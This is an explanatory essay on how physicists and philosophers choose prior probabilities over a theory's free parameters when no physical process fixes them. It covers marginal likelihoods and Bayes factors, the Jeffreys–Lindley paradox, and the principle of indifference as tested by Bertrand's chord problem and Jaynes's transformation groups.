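# Choosing priors over a theory's parameters when no physics selects their values

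## What is a prior over parameters, and what is missing when no physics supplies it?

Theories in fundamental physics usually contain free parameters, which are coefficients in the equations that the theory does not determine and that physicists find by measurement. To judge how probable a theory is, or how surprising it is that one of its parameters turned out very small, we have to distribute probability over the values the parameter could have had. This distribution is called a prior because it comes before the evidence in question. A known physical process determines the prior for some quantities, but no known process does so for the constants of fundamental physics. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, can take the place of such a process.

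### Free parameters and parameter space

Barnes (*The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life*, 2021) treats a theory as something like a set of symmetry principles that give the form of the equations but not the values of their free parameters. By his count, the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity, has 25 such parameters.

Some parameters set the strength of a force. The fine-structure constant, α, does this for electromagnetism by governing how strongly light and electrically charged particles affect each other. NIST, the US standards institute, gives its value as 0.0072973525643, or roughly 1/137.036. The constant has no units, so its value is the same in any system of measurement. The equations of electromagnetism would work just as well if α were 1/120 or 1/150, though atoms would have somewhat different sizes and spectra.

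Other parameters set the masses of particles. The electron's mass is 0.511 MeV (a MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass). The electron has two heavier relatives with the same electric charge, the muon and the tau. *Physical constants and units*, a reference appendix from Cambridge University Press, lists their masses as 105.7 and 1,777 MeV. The Standard Model includes all three masses but has no rule that determines their values.

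The parameter space of a theory is the set of all values that its free numbers could take. With one parameter it is a stretch of a line, with two it is a patch of a plane, and for the Standard Model it has 25 dimensions. Each point is a complete version of the theory with every number filled in, and measurements have narrowed our world down to a very small region around one point. The space alone does not make any region more probable than another. That requires a measure, a rule that gives each region a size. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, remarks that a measure is for all practical purposes the same as a probability distribution, which is right if the sizes can be scaled so that the whole space has size 1.

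### Credence, chance and Bayes' theorem

"Probability" can mean either a chance or a credence. A chance belongs to a physical process. For example, a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within its half-life, and a laboratory can check this figure by counting decays in a large sample. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person can have one about something that involves no chance. The millionth digit of π is fixed, but a person who has not looked it up may reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7.

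Statisticians disagree about whether to use credences. Cowan and Lista (2025), in *Statistics*, a chapter of particle physicists' reference handbook, explain that frequentists define probability as the limiting frequency of an outcome in a repeatable experiment, and so do not define a probability for a hypothesis or for the value of a parameter. Bayesians do define such probabilities, as credences. "The probability that α is below 0.01" is therefore meaningless to a frequentist but meaningful to a Bayesian, even if no process ever drew α from a distribution.

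Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing credences when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(E|H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before taking E into account. P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Suppose someone gives H a prior of 0.2, and E has probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if it is false. Then P(E) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the credence in H rises to 0.18/0.42, about 0.43.

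This calculation did not produce the 0.2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core rules. Credences in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1, and someone who learns E must drop the possibilities that conflict with it and scale up their credences in the rest proportionally. These rules leave the starting credences almost entirely open, and the question of what else should constrain them is called the problem of the priors.

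Barnes suggests thinking of a theory with free parameters as a large family of sub-theories, one for each set of parameter values. The prior for the theory sets the credence of the whole family, and the prior over its parameters divides that credence among the members. Two physicists may both give a theory a credence of 0.3 and still disagree completely about how to divide it.

### Densities, and what happens when the variable changes

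Dividing credence among the members of a continuous family takes some care. A parameter that can take any value in an interval has infinitely many possible values, and equal positive shares for all of them would add up to more than 1. The usual device is a probability density p(θ), a curve over the values of the parameter θ. The probability that θ lies between a and b is the area under the curve between those points:

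$$P(a<\theta<b)=\int_a^b p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

If a parameter must lie between 0.001 and 1, a flat prior gives equal probability to intervals of equal length. Values below 0.01 cover 0.009 of the total length of 0.999, so their probability is 0.9%. A logarithmic prior gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio. The full range covers three factors of ten, and values below 0.01 cover one of them, so their probability is 33%.

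| Range of the parameter | Flat prior | Logarithmic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 9.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 90.1% | 33.3% |

So two people can agree on the parameter's range and both mean to favour no part of it, yet the probabilities they assign to it being below 0.01 can differ by a factor of 37.

One might hope that "flat" simply means "neutral" and that the logarithmic prior is the one with a bias. The trouble is that flatness depends on how one writes the parameter down. If φ is some function of θ, then a region must keep its probability when one relabels its points, and this forces the density to change:

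$$p(\varphi) = p(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

The last factor measures how much the relabelling stretches or squeezes the line at each point. If φ is the logarithm of θ, a prior that is flat in θ becomes a density in φ that grows tenfold each time θ grows tenfold. The logarithmic prior is the one that is flat in φ. Cowan and Lista point out that, in general, a prior that is flat in a parameter is not flat in a nonlinear function of it, so different ways of writing the same problem will usually lead to different conclusions.

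Physics has many such functions. The fine-structure constant is proportional to the square of the electron's charge, and a textbook can use the charge, its square or the inverse of its square without changing any prediction. A prior that is flat in one of these is not flat in the others. Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, had to choose when they estimated how often three force strengths would agree by accident. They used a flat distribution over the inverse square, called it the simplest thing to do, and conceded that "no metric is technically defensible".

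The disagreement can be much larger than a factor of 37. The electroweak scale, the energy that sets the masses of the particles carrying the weak force, is about sixteen orders of magnitude below the Planck scale, the energy at which quantum effects of gravity should become strong. Dawid and Wells assign that separation a probability of 1/16 using a logarithmic measure. A flat prior on the ratio of the two energies would give a ratio this small a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶.

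### Where a process supplies the distribution

Bayes' theorem comes from *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763, after its author, Thomas Bayes, had died. The paper contains one problem with a physical process and one without. In the problem with a physical process, someone throws a ball onto a square table, so level that the ball is equally likely to stop on any part of a given size, and draws a line across the table through the place where it stops. Someone then throws a second ball repeatedly, and an observer who cannot see the line learns only whether the ball stopped to the left of it each time. The unknown parameter x is the chance that the second ball stops on the left, which equals the fraction of the table on that side.

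Because the table is level, the first throw gives x a flat distribution between 0 and 1. That distribution consists of chances, which anyone could check by repeating the first throw many times. If the second ball is thrown once and stops to the left of x, Bayes' theorem changes the flat density to 2x, and the probability that x is above one half becomes 3/4.

Bayes then recommended the same rule for an event of which we "absolutely know nothing antecedently to any trials", where there is no table to justify it. Price reports in his covering letter that Bayes at first built his whole solution on the flat rule, then came to suspect that not everyone would find it reasonable and moved it out of the proofs into a separate note. He had reason to worry, because a person who spreads credence evenly over x² rather than x will, after the same single throw, arrive at 7/8 where Bayes has 3/4. With the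 level table, this person is mistaken about the table, but when there is no table it is hard to say what they are mistaken about.

Hossenfelder gives a less artificial example from astronomy. Critics of the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun pointed out that the stars show no visible parallax, meaning no apparent shift in position as the Earth moves. For the idea to be right, the stars would have to be extraordinarily far away, which seemed unnatural. The critics had assumed, without grounds, that distances to the stars should resemble distances between planets. Astronomers now understand that stars and galaxies form as matter collects under gravity, and that this process sets the typical distances between them. By that standard, the Sun's distance from its neighbours is ordinary. Astronomers can also gather statistics from other solar systems and galaxies, so the distribution of these distances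 does not rest on theory alone.

No established theory describes a process that gave a constant of nature such as α its value, and there are no other values to count, since, in Hossenfelder's words, "We have only one set of laws of nature." Measuring more electrons does not help, because they all have the same mass. Further measurements make the estimate of that mass more precise but do not add a second value to the sample. Nor can the electron, the muon and the tau safely be treated as a sample of three, because nobody knows whether a common process produced their masses. The masses span a factor of nearly 3,500, which looks more like a logarithmic distribution than a flat one, but three values would be thin evidence even if they did share a process.

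### The measure problem

The measure problem is the lack of a justified rule for assigning probabilities to regions of parameter space. Dawid and Wells trace it to "the absence of a genuine physical dynamics for selecting a parameter value". Such a dynamics would be a physical process that produces parameter values with definite frequencies or chances, as the first throw does for the position of the line on the table.

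Such a process may exist even though none is known. A deeper theory might let physicists calculate α, and then α would no longer be a free parameter. Or it might contain a mechanism that could have given α many different values, each with a probability that physicists could try to discover. Dawid and Wells observe that physicists' choices of measure already tend to rely on tentative views about the deeper physics. Other proposals for choosing a measure start from symmetry or from formal rules meant to express ignorance.

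Cosmologists also use the name "measure problem" for a different problem, how to compare the numbers of different kinds of universe when a theory implies infinitely many of each. The answer depends on the order in which the universes are counted. Similarly, even numbers make up half of the integers in their usual order, but two thirds if two even numbers are listed after every odd one.

The lack of a justified prior does little harm to ordinary measurements of constants. Suppose an experiment finds that the parameter between 0.001 and 1 has the value 0.005, with a tiny uncertainty. Someone who started from the flat prior and someone who started from the logarithmic prior will agree on the value to several digits, because both densities are nearly constant over such a narrow interval. But they will disagree about how probable the theory made that value. Near 0.005 the logarithmic density is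 about 29 times the flat one, so it gives a marginal likelihood (the probability of the data under the theory, averaged over the prior) that is larger by the same factor.

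## How does averaging over parameters make evidence count for or against a theory?

A theory with a free parameter does not give the data a definite probability until the parameter has a value. Once θ has a value, the equations of a theory T yield a probability for the data D, written p(D|θ,T), which statisticians call the likelihood of that value. To get one number for the whole theory, we multiply the likelihood of each value by the prior for that value and add up the results:

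$$p(D|T)=\int p(D|\theta,T)\,p(\theta|T)\,d\theta$$

Averaging the likelihood over a theory's parameters, weighted by their prior, gives the marginal likelihood. It follows from the rule that if an outcome can happen in several mutually exclusive ways, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those ways.

The integral is an average over all the theory's sub-theories. According to Barnes, sub-theories that can account for the data raise the average, and the rest lower it. A theory whose best sub-theory fits the data perfectly can therefore still have a tiny marginal likelihood if most of its sub-theories fail to fit.

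The same calculation can be done with credences. Suppose a theory has a credence of 0.3 and its parameter has 100 equally probable values, so the sub-theory for each value has a credence of 0.003. An experiment then contradicts 98 of the sub-theories and gives the result that the other two predicted with certainty. This leaves 0.006 of the original 0.3, and that fraction, 0.02, is the theory's marginal likelihood. We reduce the credences of rival theories in the same way, then rescale all the credences so that they sum to 1. Dawid and Wells use a continuous version of this rule. If a hypothesis H allows a range R for some parameter, they assign a credence of P(H) × R₁/R to H being true with the parameter in a smaller range R₁.

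The simplest form of the marginal likelihood comes from Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*. The parameter has a flat prior from 0 to R, so its density is 1/R everywhere. The likelihood is 1 for values within a stretch of width Δθ and 0 for all other values. The integral then reduces to

$$p(D|T)=\frac{\Delta\theta}{R}$$

which is the width that fits divided by the width that the theory allows.

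A marginal likelihood affects credence only through comparison with those of other theories. For two theories,

$$\frac{P(T_2|D)}{P(T_1|D)}=\frac{p(D|T_2)}{p(D|T_1)}\times\frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two theories' marginal likelihoods, and it multiplies the odds someone gave the theories beforehand. *Quantified Naturalness from Bayesian Statistics* (Fichet 2012) lists the customary labels for its size, which go back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Below about 3 to 1 the evidence is inconclusive, at 12 to 1 it is moderate, and at 150 to 1 it is strong.

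### A range of values against a single value

Barnes compares two imaginary theories of the same number. In T1 the number has a flat prior from 0 to 1. In T2 a symmetry principle requires it to be exactly 0.5.

An experiment gives 0.45 ± 0.2. Barnes treats the error bars as hard limits, so all values from 0.25 to 0.65 fit the result and no others do. That interval covers 40% of T1's range, so T1's marginal likelihood is 0.4. T2 allows only one value, which lies inside the interval, so its marginal likelihood is 1. The Bayes factor is therefore 2.5 in favour of T2, and someone who began with even odds ends with 71% credence in T2.

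A better experiment then gives 0.50002 ± 0.00005. The value 0.5 still fits, but the range of values that fit is now only 0.0001 wide, so T1's marginal likelihood falls to 0.0001 and the Bayes factor rises to 10,000. Giving the errors sharp edges is a mild simplification. With bell-shaped errors of the same sizes, the two Bayes factors are about 2 and 7,400.

The new result counts against T1 even though T1 contains a value that fits it perfectly. T1 would have fitted a result near 0.2 or 0.9 just as well, and it spreads its total probability of 1 across all these possible results, so each gets very little. T2 puts all its probability on one result. If the better experiment had given 0.50020 ± 0.00005, T2's marginal likelihood would have been zero, while T1's would still have been 0.0001.

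Now suppose T1's number can lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The stretch that fits is as wide as before, but the range is ten times wider, so both Bayes factors grow tenfold.

| Measurement | Bayes factor for T2 if T1 allows 0 to 1 | Bayes factor for T2 if T1 allows 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 ± 0.2 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.50002 ± 0.00005 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The data are the same, but T1 now includes sub-theories with values between 1 and 10, all of which contradict both measurements. On Jeffreys' scale, that is enough to turn the rough measurement from inconclusive evidence into moderate evidence for T2. A wide prior range favors whichever theory doesn't have one, so it is not conservative in this comparison, although Fichet recommends taking the range as wide as possible as the conservative choice.

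The shape of the prior also matters. If T1 has a logarithmic prior from 0.001 to 1, its density near 0.5 is about 0.29 instead of 1, and the precise measurement favours T2 by about 35,000 to 1.

When a theory has several parameters, their penalties multiply. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) splits the marginal likelihood into the likelihood of the best-fitting value and an "Occam factor", the fraction of the prior's width that fits, named after Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more than necessary. Two parameters that must each lie in 1% of their range reduce the marginal likelihood by a factor of 10,000. Adding a parameter therefore raises the marginal likelihood only if it improves the best fit by more than enough to offset its Occam factor.

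However, a parameter that the data do not constrain carries no penalty. *Multi-system Bayesian constraints on the transport coefficients of QCD matter* (2020), a study of the hot matter produced when atomic nuclei collide, points out that the range of such a parameter cancels out of the average. Suppose T1 had another parameter, anywhere from 0 to 1,000, with no effect on the measured number. Every value would fit equally well, so the average would stay the same. Averaging penalizes a theory for the parts of a parameter's range that the data rule out, so a theory with many parameters can still have a small penalty.

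Barnes notes that when all the viable theories have the same free parameter, measuring it more precisely makes little difference to their relative odds. Their marginal likelihoods all fall, but the ratios between them stay the same if the theories share a prior for that parameter.

### A theory that loses part of its range

Experiments often fail to find the particle they search for, which excludes part of a theory's parameter range without picking out a value. Suppose a theory predicts new particles with a mass scale between 0.1 and 100 TeV (a TeV is a million MeV), and experiments exclude everything below 3 TeV. Dawid and Wells give roughly that limit for some of the particles predicted by supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model.

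With a flat prior, the excluded part is 2.9 TeV of the 99.9 TeV range, so the theory loses about 3% of its weight. With a logarithmic prior, the excluded part is 1.48 of the range's three factors of ten, so the theory loses about 49%.

Suppose the theory began at even odds with a rival that predicted no new particles. With the flat prior, the search lowers the theory's 0.5 to 0.485 while the rival's stays at 0.5, so after rescaling the theory's credence is 49%. With the logarithmic prior, the theory's 0.5 falls to 0.254 and its credence is 34%. Two physicists who agree about the experiment and the range can therefore disagree about whether the search was almost irrelevant or a real setback for the theory.

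A wide range has the opposite effect here to the one it had on T1. If the mass scale could lie anywhere up to 100,000 TeV, the logarithmic prior would cover six factors of ten, the loss would be 25% and the final credence 43%. A theory that allows very heavy particles loses less credence when a search finds nothing. It would also gain less from a discovery, because its prior assigns less probability to the mass found.

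### Why the prior fades in estimation but not in comparison

Bayes' theorem also applies inside a single theory, to the question of which value its parameter has:

$$p(\theta|D,T)=\frac{p(D|\theta,T)\,p(\theta|T)}{p(D|T)}$$

When we estimate a parameter, the marginal likelihood is the denominator in Bayes' theorem. The flat and logarithmic priors gave nearly the same estimate earlier with precise data because each prior's density is close to a constant, c, over the values that fit. This c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For T1 after the precise measurement, c is 1 if the range is 0 to 1 and 0.1 if the range is 0 to 10, but the estimate is the same.

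When we compare T1 with T2, c doesn't cancel, because it multiplies T1's marginal likelihood but not T2's. In *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, Hu and McEwen (2026) note that the prior's influence on an estimate typically "washes out" as data accumulate, but the marginal likelihood is always sensitive to the volume that the prior covers. They add that when the data are very informative, replacing one flat prior with another changes the marginal likelihood by exactly the ratio of the two densities. For the same reason, a prior with no upper limit can be harmless in estimation but useless in comparison, because c would be zero.

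### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Statisticians know an extreme case of this sensitivity as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It concerns a null hypothesis that gives a parameter one exact value θ₀, as T2 does, and an alternative that spreads a prior of width τ around that value. An experiment with uncertainty σ produces an estimate that lies z uncertainties away from θ₀. If τ is much larger than σ and the prior is bell-shaped, Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null as

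$$B\approx\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

The exponential measures how well θ₀ fits relative to the best value. At z = 3 it is 0.011, so the best value fits 90 times better. The factor τ/σ penalizes the alternative for its wide prior. If the prior is 1,000 times wider than the uncertainty, B is about 11, and the data favour the null. The frequentist p-value for the same data is 0.3%. This is the probability of a deviation at least this large if the null is true, and most people would take it as evidence against the null.

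Jeffreys described the effect in 1939, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in a 1957 paper. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, retells Lindley's case with a prior as wide as the scatter of a single observation. With n observations, the Bayes factor for the null is

$$B=\sqrt{1+n}\;\exp\left(-\frac{n z^2}{2(1+n)}\right)$$

Now fix z at 1.96, where the p-value is 5%, and let n grow.

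| Observations | Distance of the estimate from θ₀, in units of one observation's scatter | Bayes factor for the null | Credence in the null, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 16,818 | 0.015 | 19 | 95% |

In the last row, a frequentist can be 95% confident that θ differs from θ₀, while a Bayesian is 95% sure that it does not. They disagree because, with more observations, the same z corresponds to an estimate much closer to θ₀. The estimate is then more probable under the null, which has all of its probability at θ₀, than under the alternative, which has most of its probability on values much further away.

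Robert denies that this is paradoxical. The formula stays the same if we keep a single observation and let n stand for the width of the prior, so the effect is about priors. Someone who spreads the alternative over an ever larger range gives less and less probability to values near the data, and should not expect the data to favour it. He also objects to holding z fixed. If the null is false, z grows with the number of observations instead of staying at 1.96. Suppose the true value lies 0.1 of an observation's scatter from θ₀. After 10,000 observations, z will be about 10, and the exponential, at around 10⁻²², will outweigh any reasonable penalty for width.

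Robert's second point means that enough data will settle which theory is right, whatever the prior. But making the prior ten times wider still multiplies the Bayes factor by ten, however long the experiment runs. Cousins quotes the statistician Robert Kass, who calls Bayes factors "contaminated by a constant that does not go away asymptotically". The constant matters most when the evidence is limited.

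Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, calculates when changing the prior's width reverses the verdict. With 50 observations and z = 2, a prior width of 0.8 (again in units of one observation's scatter) gives a Bayes factor for the null of 0.83, slightly against it. A width of 1.5 gives 1.47, slightly in favour. Both are inconclusive on Jeffreys' scale. Lovric's example with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96 is more troubling, because the factor rises from 0.62 to 20.7 as the width goes from 0.05 to 2. Stronger results are harder to reverse. With 50 observations and z = 3, only a prior wider than 12.7 would turn the evidence in favour of the null.

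One might answer that nobody should use such wide priors. Cousins reports an argument of this kind from the statistician David Cox, that a test of θ₀ is usually worth doing only if the serious alternatives lie fairly close to it. If τ/σ stays constant as σ shrinks, the paradox goes away. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) reaches the same result with a prior that represents indifference to the sample size.

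But Cousins thinks that particle physicists often have good reason to hold wide priors. He describes a 1980s search for a decay of the long-lived neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model forbids this decay at any rate the experiment could detect. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above one in 10⁸ decays, and the new one aimed to reach one in 10¹². Cousins says his own prior probably had a width of about 10⁻⁸, which makes τ/σ about 10,000. A deviation of four times the uncertainty would then have given a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of no new decay. A colleague whose prior had a width of 10⁻¹⁰ would have got odds of 30 to 1 in favour of the decay from the same data. Cousins concludes that the width appears to be personal and subjective.

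The paradox also depends on giving one exact value a substantial credence of its own. Some statisticians object that nobody in their fields believes an effect is exactly zero. Cousins replies that physicists do hold such beliefs, for example that the photon's mass is exactly zero, and that the null can be a small region instead of a point, provided the region is much narrower than the measurement's uncertainty.

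*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes different priors as encoding different hypotheses, with different theoretical commitments about the parameters. This suggests a more general defence of the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the prior. On this view, T1 with a range of 0 to 1 and T1 with a range of 0 to 10 are different theories, so the same data can rightly support them to different degrees. The defence works well when a theorist has reasons for the range, but it helps less when the theory consists only of equations that work for any value, because physicists who accept those equations may have no theoretical commitment that favours one range over the other.

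### Why writing the data into a theory gains nothing

Supporters of T1 might try to escape the penalty by changing their theory after the precise measurement. Their new theory, T1′, adds that the number lies within 0.00005 of 0.5. Every value T1′ allows fits the measurement, except for a tiny range at one edge, so its marginal likelihood is essentially 1, as good as T2's.

Barnes shows that the penalty has only moved. T1′ is T1 plus a further statement, so its prior is the credence in T1 multiplied by the probability that T1 gave to the further statement:

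$$P(T_1')=P(T_1)\times 0.0001$$

If T1 and T2 each began with a credence of 0.5, T1′ began with 0.00005. The Bayes factor between T2 and T1′ is 1, but the prior odds are 10,000 to 1, so the posterior odds are the same as between T2 and the original T1. T1′ is the small group of sub-theories that survived the measurement, and its prior credence doesn't include the credence of those that failed. The same applies if a theorist responds to the failed search by announcing that the mass scale was always between 3 and 100 TeV. The search doesn't count against the narrower theory, but that theory started with only 97% or 51% of the original theory's credence.

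This argument doesn't apply to T2, because T2's value comes from a symmetry principle that physicists could have found credible before the measurement. It wouldn't apply to T1′ either if a supporter could give a reason of that kind for expecting a value near 0.5. Without such a reason, giving T1′ a high prior means using the measurement twice, once to choose the prior and once as evidence.

This raises a difficulty for the constants of nature, whose values physicists usually knew before anyone thought about priors for them. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that, on the Bayesian account, evidence we already have cannot support a theory, because the probability of that evidence is already 1. Barnes answers that the order of discovery is irrelevant. The marginal likelihood is the probability the theory gives the data when we don't assume the data, and the prior over the parameters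 has to come from the theory and its mathematical background alone. We therefore can't use the data to choose a prior, but a theory whose equations work equally well for every value gives us little guidance on which prior to choose.

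## Can ignorance or symmetry fix the prior?

When nothing in a theory favours one value of a parameter over another, it seems natural to treat all the values alike. This is the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. His 1921 version, quoted in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (Shackel 2007), gives several alternatives equal probability if there is "no known reason" to assert one rather than another. If we know of nothing that favours any face of a die, for example, each of the six gets a probability of 1/6.

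Astronomers used the idea long before it had that name. In *Indifference*, a chapter on symmetry and probability, van Fraassen (1989) retells an argument that Daniel Bernoulli made in the 1730s. The six planets then known all orbit within 7.5° of the plane of the Sun's equator. Bernoulli assumed that if chance had set the orbits, every inclination from 0° to 90° would be equally probable, so each planet would have a 1 in 12 chance of falling within 7.5°. If the planets were independent, the probability that all six would do so is (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million, and he concluded that the alignment was not due to chance.

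He was right, because the planets formed from a single rotating disc. But his number is less secure, because we could be indifferent about where in the sky an orbit's axis points instead of about its angle of inclination. Only a small patch of sky lies close to the Sun's axis, so the probability for each planet falls to 0.0086 and the probability for all of them together to about 4 in 10 trillion. Both numbers are small enough to support Bernoulli's conclusion, but they differ by a factor of almost a million.

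### Several answers to one question

Van Fraassen's simplest example of the difficulty is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If we are indifferent about the edge length, the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to 4 cm², and a 1 cm edge means a 1 cm² face, so indifference about the face area gives 1/4. Indifference about the volume, which can be up to 8 cm³, gives 1/8. We know nothing about the factory that would justify spreading probability evenly over one of these quantities rather than another.

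A common reply is that the question is incomplete until we know which quantity the factory varies evenly. Van Fraassen answers that this abandons the principle, which was meant to give us probabilities when we lack that kind of information.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1889. He asked how probable it is that a random chord of a circle, meaning a straight line across it, is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is longer than the sides exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre.

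We can fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let its direction vary evenly over 180°. The long chords are the ones that pass through the triangle, which takes up 60° at that corner, so the probability of a long chord is 1/3. If we instead spread the distance between the chord and the centre evenly from zero to a full radius, the probability is 1/2, because the long chords are those within half a radius of the centre. If we spread the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because a quarter of that area lies within half a radius of the centre.

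Bertrand's paradox can arise even with a finite number of chords. Bertrand blamed the infinite number, because he thought "choose at random" was not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many cases. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) recreates the puzzle with finite sets of chords in which every chord is equally probable, and the probability of drawing a long chord still depends on the choice of set. If we take all the chords that join a large number of evenly spaced points on the circle, about a third of them are long. If we take a large number of evenly spaced parallel chords, about half are.

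*The Principles of Probability* (2025) attributes the paradox to a mistake about what indifference can do. Bertrand's question doesn't distinguish one direction from another, so indifference requires a distribution that stays the same when we rotate the circle. All three of Bertrand's distributions meet this condition. So do many others, and any number between 0 and 1 is the answer under at least one of them.

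### Indifference to the choice of units

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the principle could be saved by applying it to whole problems instead of to events. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) starts from the premise that consistency requires us to assign the same prior in two problems if we have the same information in both. We therefore look for changes that turn our problem into another one about which we have the same information. Mathematicians call a suitable set of such changes a transformation group, and Jaynes named his method after it.

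One of his examples is an unknown rate λ, such as the number of radioactive decays per second in a sample. Two observers watch the same sample with watches that run at different speeds, so a rate that one of them writes as λ is qλ for the other. Let f be one observer's prior density and g the other's. Both describe the same physical rate, so they must give the same probability to the same range of rates:

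$$f(\lambda)\,d\lambda=g(q\lambda)\,d(q\lambda)$$

which means that f(λ) = q g(qλ). If neither observer knows anything about the timescale of the process, they are in the same state of knowledge, and f and g must be the same function. Then f(λ) = q f(qλ), and setting λ to 1 gives

$$f(q)=\frac{f(1)}{q}$$

for every positive q. The density is proportional to 1/λ, which is the logarithmic prior. (Without limits on the range, it is not normalizable.) With any other prior, a change of units would change the form of the prior, so the observers would have known something about the timescale after all. Similar reasoning about a position, when nobody knows where zero should be, leads to a flat prior.

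Van Fraassen shows that a logarithmic prior resolves the cube factory paradox, as long as the range excludes zero. If edges run from 1 to 3 cm, the probability of an edge below 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 0.631. The faces then run from 1 to 9 cm², and the probability of a face below 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, also 0.631. Squaring a quantity doubles both logarithms in the ratio, and the factor of two cancels. For the same reason, a physicist who uses a logarithmic prior need not choose between the electron's charge, its square and the inverse of its square.

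Quantities that add up to a total cause more trouble. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half of it is water. A logarithmic prior on water's share of the total gives 0.267, while a logarithmic prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) admits that he does not see how to apply his method to such mixtures. Two particle masses raise the same difficulty, since we can describe them by their ratio or by one particle's share of the total mass.

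Jaynes's argument from units has a more basic limit when applied to constants of nature. It gives no prior for the fine-structure constant α, which is about 1/137 in any units. It may not give one for the electron's mass either. That number does change with the units, but we usually want to explain its ratio to another mass, such as the muon's or the Planck mass, and the ratio has no units. To get the logarithmic prior for a pure number, we would have to assume that multiplying it by any factor leaves us equally ignorant, which is very nearly the same as assuming the logarithmic prior itself.

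### Jaynes's straws and Drory's stick

Jaynes also argued that Bertrand's problem has a unique answer. He pictured long straws falling onto a circle on the floor. The problem is stated without specifying which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies, so he required the answer not to depend on any of these.

Let r be the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint of the chord. If the observer's direction does not matter, the density of midpoints per unit area depends only on r. If the size of the circle does not matter either, Jaynes showed that the density must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive q, which makes the probability of a long chord (1/2)^q. This excludes the distribution that gave 1/3 but allows the ones that gave 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2). A straw that crosses one circle will usually also cross a slightly shifted circle, with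 its midpoint in a different place relative to the centre. If the circle's position does not matter, both circles must have the same distribution, which requires q = 1, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the prediction.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries. Suppose we throw a dart and draw the chord whose midpoint is where it lands. If we shift the circle, that point stays fixed but the chord through it changes. With a thrown straw, the line stays fixed and the chord's midpoint moves. For the shift to make no difference in the dart case, q must now be 2, which gives the answer 1/4.

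To get 1/3, Drory picked a random point on the circle, balanced a pointed stick there and let it fall. In 700 attempts the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were long, a proportion of 0.339. This is close to 1/3 and much too far from 1/2 to be chance. The symmetries alone therefore do not select an answer. They become definite equations only after we decide how to pick the chord, and we wanted to derive that choice from the symmetries.

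Shackel finds a similar gap in the argument. Jaynes matches chords of different circles whenever they lie on the same straight line. This makes sense for straws, but Bertrand asked about a chord of only one circle.

In Jaynes's defence, indifference has had successes in physics. He points out that James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which molecular arrangements were equally possible, with no data on how often each occurred. Experiments confirmed one prediction that had seemed to contradict common sense. Jaynes also explains that real straws should obey his formula because someone whose aim is uncertain over an area much larger than the circle cannot consistently produce different distributions on neighbouring circles.

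But this explanation depends on a physical fact about the thrower. If the thrower had better aim, the formula would fail, and we could discover this from a series of throws. Van Fraassen argues more generally that even if indifference always gave a unique answer, pure thought could not guarantee that the answer matched frequencies in nature, because that is a matter of fact. For α, we know of no physical process that set its value, and we cannot observe the value being set again.

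In 2014, Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi proposed averaging over all processes in Bertrand's problem instead of choosing one. Shackel had already objected that such an average requires weights for the different processes. There are infinitely many ways to assign them, so the paradox would return in the choice of weights.

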